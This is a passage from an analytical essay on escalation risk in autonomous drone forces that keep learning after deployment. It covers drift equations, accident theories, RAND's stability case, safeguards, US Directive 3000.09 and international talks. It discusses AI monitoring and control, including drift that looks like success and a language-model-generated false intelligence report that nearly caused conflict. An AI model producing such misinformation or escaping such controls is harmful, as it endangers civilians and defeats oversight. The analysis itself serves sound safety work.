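Ordinary records can give some warning before escalation begins. When correction barely exceeds amplification, the drift recovers slowly from each small shock, and an engineer can measure the speed of recovery without disturbing the force. In the linear equation, the typical error of this estimate is about √(2r/T), where r is the recovery rate, c − a, and T is the length of the record. If r is 0.5 per hour, a hundred hours of records give 0.5 with an error of about 0.1. If r is 0.01, the error is about 0.014, so an engineer cannot tell from the same records whether the force is stable.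 The error is therefore larger, relative to r, for forces closer to instability. The method also assumes that the rates of correction and amplification stayed constant during the record, which is unlikely if the enemy changed tactics halfway through.

Engineers can partly estimate the two rates before escalation, from trials and quiet periods, but they can learn how the enemy affects those rates only once the fighting has started.

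Fujimoto and Benz contrast this kind of problem with nuclear arms control. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used a neutron detector to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. One possible reason, based on the drift equation, is that a force's amplification, unlike a missile's neutron signature, depends partly on what is in the area and how the other side behaves. An inspector could therefore get different measurements in March and April from identical software.

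### Whether the EPR ratio is falsifiable

Ruhangariyo describes the EPR ratio as falsifiable. Only a force that has a good ratio, meets the assumptions, and still drifts without bound could count against it.

That result would be hard to observe because the theorem concerns an average over many endless runs, while a real campaign happens once and ends. The drift in any finite record has a largest value, so no such record can show directly that the drift was unbounded.

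The prediction becomes testable if it includes a value for the mean square. With a at 0.5, c at 1.0 and s² at 0.04, the linear equation predicts that the mean square will settle at 0.04. If engineers measured those values, then ran a hundred simulated campaigns and found that the mean square settled at 0.4, either the equation or the measurements would have to be wrong. The same result would not contradict a prediction that a ratio of 2 merely keeps the mean square bounded, because 0.4 is also bounded.

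Analysts must also take the measurements before any escalation occurs. If they work out the amplification rate from the escalation itself, every force that escalates will appear to have had a bad ratio, and the theory can never fail. A fair test needs a published formula, a fixed procedure for measuring each rate and a check of the assumptions, all settled before the trial begins. Predictions based on the ratio are then falsifiable for a simulated force. Calling them falsifiable for a weapon in combat would overstate what can be tested, because nobody can repeat the war.

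### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists and political scientists debated a similar question long before armies had learning weapons. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are bound to have serious accidents. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop a failure from spreading. When a system has both properties, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one that no single part explains. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he considered them inherent in the system, though he thought they could still be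 rare.

In Perrow's theory, tight coupling means having little slack, whereas the coupling between drone units measures how strongly one unit influences another. The twenty drones have plenty of slack because they update daily, which lets someone inspect the new threshold overnight. A force that adapts within minutes and pools its reports has very little slack, and according to Perrow's theory it will eventually have an accident.

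This prediction differs from the one in the drift equation. Unstable drift needs no failure, whereas Perrow's accident needs several to coincide, such as a link failing on the same afternoon that an engineer loads the wrong version of the software. Such an accident can happen even in a force whose correction comfortably exceeds its amplification. Perrow's theory therefore does not directly support the design claim, but it does cast doubt on the idea that good design would make such a force safe, because each additional safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

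Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to run such systems. Their complexity requires people at the scene who are free to deal with surprises, but their tight coupling requires strict central rules because there is no time to deliberate. A drone with delegated authority decides at the scene, but it follows a rule that people fixed in advance, so it is no freer to deal with a real surprise than it would be under strict central rules.

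The opposing school, high-reliability theory, began with researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, all dangerous operations with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, crews with the authority to halt an operation, and constant practice that included learning from small mistakes.

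Some of this carries over to autonomous forces. The X-62A team kept two safety pilots aboard and still changed the aircraft's software overnight. Learning from small mistakes is harder, because someone has to notice them. Everyone on a carrier's deck can see a jet miss the arresting wire, but a drone's strike on a tractor may be recorded as a success. Someone also has to act on the mistakes. Tests had shown years before 2003 that the Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft, but the army did not teach its crews about the problem.

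In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support high reliability theory.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a collection of essays, retells one of his cases. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. An officer recognised the mistake before any nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

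The alarm network was meant to make the bases safer, but a bear in Minnesota caused it to send a war warning to Wisconsin. Both schools can cite the incident as evidence, because the network failed and then a person caught the failure. That was possible because Volk had an officer with enough time to think. If drones were allowed to return fire whenever a neighbouring unit reported an attack, a false report could spread in the same way with nobody in a position to question it. The high-reliability school has the better case for forces that learn between missions, while Perrow has the better case for forces that learn within minutes. Neither school studied systems that an enemy was trying to confuse, so the high-reliability school's optimism is harder to extend to war.

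### The case that military AI stabilises

A broader dispute concerns what military AI does to the risk of war in general. In July 2025 the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak judged that AI was unlikely to bring about a major new war and might on balance strengthen international stability. They examined six ways in which it could contribute to one:

- AI shifts the balance of power, and leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
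- A state attacks first because it fears that a rival is about to gain an advantage.
- Wars become cheaper in lives and money.
- AI causes upheaval at home, and leaders deflect the anger abroad.
- AI takes military action that nobody intended.
- Decision aids give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and his colleagues accept that all six are possible. They doubt that any would directly trigger a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the damage.

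This argument is strong because it assumes only that governments still choose whether to go to war, not that AI works well. Neither the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988 nor that of the American surveillance drone in 2019 led to a wider war. In Richardson's terms, Burdette and his colleagues think restraint between major powers is already strong, so reaction rates could rise a good deal without outweighing it.

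AI might also help directly. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that it could pick out real signals from noise in a crisis, and that surveillance from space could give leaders more time to decide. Precise long-range conventional weapons would give them an alternative to nuclear ones. Edward Geist, whose view appears in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI may do more for deception than for finding targets. If so, a state could not be confident of destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, and would have less reason to try. (For the twenty drones, better decoys could have the opposite effect, since they would put more mistakes into the reports from which the program learns.)

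Other writers are less confident. The essay collection is generally pessimistic about the short to medium term, partly because new technologies leave less time for decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that better AI could make nuclear systems safer in some cases and cause overconfidence in others, depending on whether people's trust matches what the technology can do.

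An incident during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026 bears on the dispute. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that a false report had circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*).

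The incident matches the last of the six pathways, bad information from a decision aid. Burdette and his colleagues could answer that it ended as a close call, as they would expect. But Biddle stresses that the model made the error under direct human supervision, so oversight did not stop the false report from reaching people who were ready to act on it. The account comes from CNN's sources, and one close call is weak evidence of how often such a mistake would lead to fighting. The incident also involved no weapon that learned from its own strikes.

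Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, dispute the assumption that leaders will restrain escalation. They argue that current AI amplifies people's blind spots, speeds up escalation and overwhelms decision-makers with information in a crisis. If they are right, AI weakens the restraint on which the RAND conclusion depends. Rules that reserve the launch decision for people, such as the late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi cited in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, would not address their worry, because AI could still mislead or rush the person who decides.

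### How far the two sides disagree

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues are often on the other side of this debate, but their 2024 paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, addresses a different question. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They worry that a government will find wars easier to start when it risks fewer of its own soldiers, and that better weapons make this worse. Small conflicts would then become more frequent, and some would spread. They expect autonomous weapons to become central to warfare, possibly within five to ten years of 2024.

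| Work | Question | Period | Must policies adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, July 2025 | Will AI set off a major war? | Future wars | No |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2024 | Will autonomous weapons make wars politically easier to start? | Five to ten years | No |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025 | Which dangers of AI weapons do existing rules miss? | Weapons in use or development | No, though adaptation is one of the dangers |
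| Ruhangariyo | When does a learning force keep its drift bounded? | None | Yes |

The RAND study and the 2024 paper overlap on one point, whether making wars cheaper makes them more likely. Both could still be right if autonomous weapons led to more small conflicts and hardly any major ones. The evidence on the political mechanism is mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, used a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects was guaranteed. It also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention in a proposed scenario, while moral arguments had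 the most influence. That counts against the idea that voters back a war because machines will fight it, but only for one country and one scenario.

The 2025 paper comes closer to escalation instability, since it lists unplanned escalation and drift after deployment among the risks of AI weapons. But it uses "drift" to mean that performance worsens over time, as when a targeting model encounters vehicles it has not seen before. A model's performance can worsen in this way without the model becoming more ready to fire, and the twenty drones' threshold can fall while their reported hit rate improves. The paper also describes the risks as failures "already observed or anticipated", so a risk it lists may not have happened yet.

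The RAND conclusion does not settle the design claim either, because it concerns only the start of major wars. The twenty drones could drift to a threshold of 70 in a war already under way and kill many people who would otherwise have lived.

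## Technical limits, testing and rules

An army can guard against escalation instability without knowing how likely it is. Engineers and commanders can limit how a drone fleet learns, how its drones influence one another, how long an error lasts and how much force the fleet can use in total.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Military cost | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Amplification is zero until the next update | Drones can't adjust to new camouflage | One update may absorb weeks of misleading reports |
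| Cap on each update | Large drift grows more slowly | Useful lessons also arrive slowly | Small steps add up |
| Separate model for each unit | Less coupling | Each unit has less data to learn from | Models trained on the same footage share mistakes |
| Limits on shared learning | Less coupling | Warnings about new decoys spread slowly | A unit can still drift by itself |
| Automatic pauses | Faster correction | An enemy may trigger them on purpose | Drift may not set off the trigger |
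| Limits on time, area and number of engagements | A ceiling on total force | The force can't exploit a sudden opportunity | Strikes within the limits may hit the wrong things |

A cap on updates mainly gives commanders more time to notice drift. Suppose the learning program can move the twenty drones' threshold by at most half a point a day. Commanders who can tolerate 3 points of drift then have at least six days to notice a problem, however strong the amplification. If nobody checks, the threshold could be 15 points too low after a month. Bychkov's swarm needed weight decay as well as a step limit because a step limit slows drift but doesn't stop it.

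Limiting shared learning can make the size of the force matter less. In the earlier example, twelve units that all learned from one another at a strength of 0.1 were unstable because each received a total influence of 1.1. If each unit learns only from two neighbours in a ring, that total is 0.2 however many units commanders add. But news of a decoy may have to pass through six exchanges to reach the far side of the ring. Giving each unit only its own data has a bigger drawback, because with a twelfth of the strike reports, the random error in a unit's estimate of its hit rate is about three and a half times as large.

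Automatic pauses depend on a good trigger. Suppose a force attacks eight objects a day on average, and the attacks are independent. A rule that pauses the force after sixteen attacks in a day would stop a force that is working normally about once in four months. If drift raised the average to twelve attacks a day, the rule would take about six days to react. Lowering the trigger to twelve attacks cuts this delay to about two days, but the rule then stops a force that is working normally about every nine days. Real attacks cluster because vehicles travel in convoys, so false alarms would be more common than calculated here. It is better to pause the force when the threshold itself falls below a set level, if engineers can read it directly.

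### A frozen policy with a cap on engagements

Suppose commanders combine two of these safeguards. They freeze the recognition model and the threshold of 90 for thirty days, and they allow the whole force twelve engagements a day. To enforce the cap under jamming, the ground crew arms only twelve drones each morning, with one warhead each. The other eight fly as scouts.

The force can then engage at most 360 times in the thirty days, and its drift stays at zero. If the scores are accurate probabilities, every object the drones attack has at least a 90% chance of being an enemy vehicle. The table shows what each safeguard contributes.

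| | Most engagements in 30 days | Most wrongful strikes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, no cap | No fixed limit | 10% of engagements |
| Cap, but the threshold falls to 70 | 360 | 108 |
| Frozen policy and cap | 360 | 36 |
| Both, but the enemy switches to delivery vans and scores above 90 are right only 60% of the time | 360 | 144 |

In the last row, conditions have changed but the policy has not drifted. The freeze keeps the drones from learning bad lessons, but it also keeps them from learning to tell the enemy's vans from everyone else's.

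The cap also makes the force considerably less effective. Suppose each drone finds one target on three days out of five. With a shared counter and working radios, the force would make about eleven strikes a day. With twelve drones armed in advance, it would make about seven, because some armed drones find nothing while some scouts find targets they cannot attack.

Capping one side's drone strikes can also limit the other side's. In Richardson's equations, two sides with reaction rates of 1.2 and restraint rates of 1 escalate without limit. If one side can never exceed twelve drone strikes a day, the other settles at no more than 14.4, provided it has no standing grievance and reacts only to those strikes. However, the exchange may stay at that level instead of dying out, and an enemy will also react to artillery and missiles that the cap does not cover.

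Neither safeguard controls where the strikes land, so the commanders need a limit on area as well. They also need someone to compare the next version of the software with the authorised one before the freeze ends.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, so it would apply to the twenty drones. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A drone without a radio could presumably comply if people exercised enough judgment in choosing its area, time window and targets.

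Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by striking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on a farmer's tractor would count as an unintended engagement. But if drift led the drones to attack twice as many real enemy trucks as their commanders expected, the force could escalate without any of the extra strikes counting as unintended.

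Weapons must also complete each engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match their commanders' intentions, or else end the engagement or get further input from an operator. This is a local safety constraint, so it does not stop the shared threshold from falling. Commanders could include a force-wide cap among the constraints, but the directive does not require them to.

After a weapon's first round of operational testing, the directive requires further testing of later changes to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can require additional tests of each new "operating state", a term broad enough to include a new threshold. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions or other features differ enough from the approved ones to fall outside the earlier approval.

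Each modified system is compared with the version the officials approved, not with the previous version. Thirty small changes could therefore together require a new review even if none of them would alone. However, the directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference, and someone has to keep track of the accumulated changes.

It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. This raises corrective authority because engineers can correct bad behaviour sooner. The same ability lets them retrain the weapon every night on its own strike reports.

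Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), gives more detailed procedures for testing military AI. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual would cover the drones' recognition model but probably not the program that adjusts their threshold to earn points for hits. The directive's general testing requirements would still apply to that program, but testers would lack a detailed procedure for it, even though it is the part of the system most likely to cause drift.

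For the systems it does cover, the manual has several requirements that bear on drift:

- Test plans must make clear when, how and how often developers train the models.
- Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see.
- Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger further testing after the weapon enters service.
- Test organisations must support monitoring of fielded systems, including the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
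- They must also enable timely detection of data drift, a change in what the system observes.

The enemy's switch to delivery vans is data drift, which differs from policy drift because it can happen while the policy stays frozen.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, argues that only real-world testing uncovers some hidden failures, and that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. This matters most for retesting, because the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and an army that updates its software every night has little time for other kinds of testing.

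### Testing systems together

The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The manual defines emergent behaviour as something unexpected that arises when simple components interact within a complex AI system, and requires testers to consider the combined results of several models in one system. Neither expressly requires testing separately approved systems together, or testing with as many units as commanders will deploy.

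What gets tested together therefore depends on where the Pentagon draws the boundary of a system. If it buys the twenty drones and their learning program as a single package, testers should examine them together. If a second contractor's drones later start contributing strike reports, each system might pass its own tests while nobody tests them together. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, it would be harder to leave a learning program that served both groups of drones out of testing.

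Testers also need to record how a weapon's permissions and firing threshold change over time. Oktenli, who proposed restoring firing permission slowly, notes in a Modern War Institute article that current rules already call for tests under jamming and other degraded conditions. The rules do not explicitly require testers to plot a weapon's changing permissions, and the same could be said of its firing threshold.

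The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) deals with interaction more directly. It sets out research priorities and safety practices for AI, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for AI agents is "multi-agent stability", based on the finding that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The practices it describes include a cap on how many agents can run at once, which the twelve mutually reinforcing units needed, as well as isolation between agents and limits set beforehand on how far a failure can spread.

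Another principle is that monitoring for drift must not rely on an agent's own reports. Such a monitor could catch a drone that counts a burning tractor as a truck, if the monitor has another source of information about the wreck.

The Consensus is guidance for companies that build and use software agents. It does not bind armies, and it states that knowledge about multi-agent systems is less mature than that behind some of its other principles. It offers no test a commander could use to decide whether twelve units are too many.

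### The 2026 revision and practice

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update, so the directive's 2023 requirements may no longer be current. The memorandum also ordered work on standard methods for testing AI in national security, but no 2026 revision of the manual is known.

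The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also to keep AI systems controllable. It defines this as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to corrective authority, but it sets no time limit. A supervisor who can correct the threshold only the next day would satisfy the definition, even if the force learns within minutes.

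The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of a draft defence bill would require methods for intervention or termination, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Analysts could use such records to begin estimating whether a force had become readier to fire. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two thirds for the operational test office, which would have to judge whether the weapons work as expected.

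A congressional watchdog found that some military AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Outsiders have trouble checking compliance for particular weapons because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

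### International talks

Support for voluntary international principles fell at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in Spain in February 2026. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its agreement. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the previous one in Seoul in 2024. This time the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined. The new agreement was meant to put the earlier summits' principles into practice, and the countries most likely to field large autonomous forces did not sign once the commitments became more specific.

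Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, had gone on for more than a decade without success. Hiebert reports that a new round involving 128 countries began in Geneva in March 2026. Their mandate ran until September, and a review conference in November was to decide what to do with the draft text. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed. In November governments decided to begin developing international rules.

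It is not yet clear whether those rules will cover weapons that keep learning after deployment. A rule that required only a review before deployment would miss the twenty drones' drift, which begins once they start reporting results. To catch it, the rule would have to require a new review when the policy had moved a set distance from the version that passed the first review. Limits on area, duration and number of engagements would be easier to write, because they apply whether or not a weapon learns.

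Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which Bengio and colleagues cite, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. It requires measures to eliminate or reduce the risk that a system's outputs will influence its future operation through feedback loops. This risk matches the drones' problem quite well, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Measures between adversaries

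Armies that cannot agree on limits may still agree to exchange information. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms control, which sets limits or reductions, from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation. They think it may be too early for arms control on AI because governments are still working out how they want to use it. Private companies also do much of the development, and the technology may change during negotiations. Confidence-building measures are less affected by these problems because they don't require anyone to define or count a forbidden kind of software.

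The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. States with autonomous forces would use a hotline mainly to explain accidents. In the earlier example, where a third of all strikes were accidents, the exchange dies out only if each side accepts more than half of the other's accidents as accidents. A hotline might achieve that, as long as neither side uses it to excuse deliberate attacks. It would not help if the weapons retaliated before anyone used it.

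A government could give advance notice that its drones in a certain area return fire automatically, so that an enemy patrol would not set them off by mistake. This could prevent some inadvertent escalation, but the enemy would also learn where to send decoys. Armies would probably share such information more readily in a tense peace than in a war.

An agreed pause might be easier to check than the treaty circuit breaker discussed earlier, because it would need no shared measure of escalation and no inspection of the other side's software. Two sides could agree to launch no autonomous strikes during the same hour each day, and either would soon notice if the other broke the agreement. Supervisors could use the hour to reset thresholds and review strikes. The pause would suit forces whose behaviour changes over days, but it could come too late to stop a faster exchange. One that doubled every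 three and a half minutes could double about seventeen times in an hour, and the next pause might be most of a day away.

### Speed and predictability

All these measures require armies to give up some speed or flexibility, and competition makes that hard. If only one side froze its recognition models for a month, its opponent could change camouflage in the first week and benefit for the other three. Neither would fall behind if both froze their models, but neither can easily see whether the other has done so, so each has a reason to keep updating.

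Recent American policy shows this pressure. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force, who says that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" when it faces a fast-moving threat. Hiebert describes similar pressure on suppliers. Anthropic refused to license its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and reached a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. Hiebert quotes Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, who warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line starts "a race to the bottom". However, OpenAI said its deal kept its models in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves.

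The counterargument is that commanders want predictable weapons, because a drone that attacks friendly troops is a military failure regardless of its effect on escalation. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) made this case in a letter to the Pentagon about the 90-day revision. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident. An adversary might provoke such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the military had fielded too quickly. Cummings likewise argues that weapons must be precise and predictable, and that generative AI is therefore highly unsuitable for them. She favours rigorous testing over outright bans.

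This reply is convincing for failures that commanders can see and that hurt their own side. After the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, Pentagon advisers called for more operator control. The reply is less convincing when drift looks like success. A commander whose drones report more hits every week has little reason to ask for a slower learning program, so she needs to see the firing threshold as well as the hit rate.
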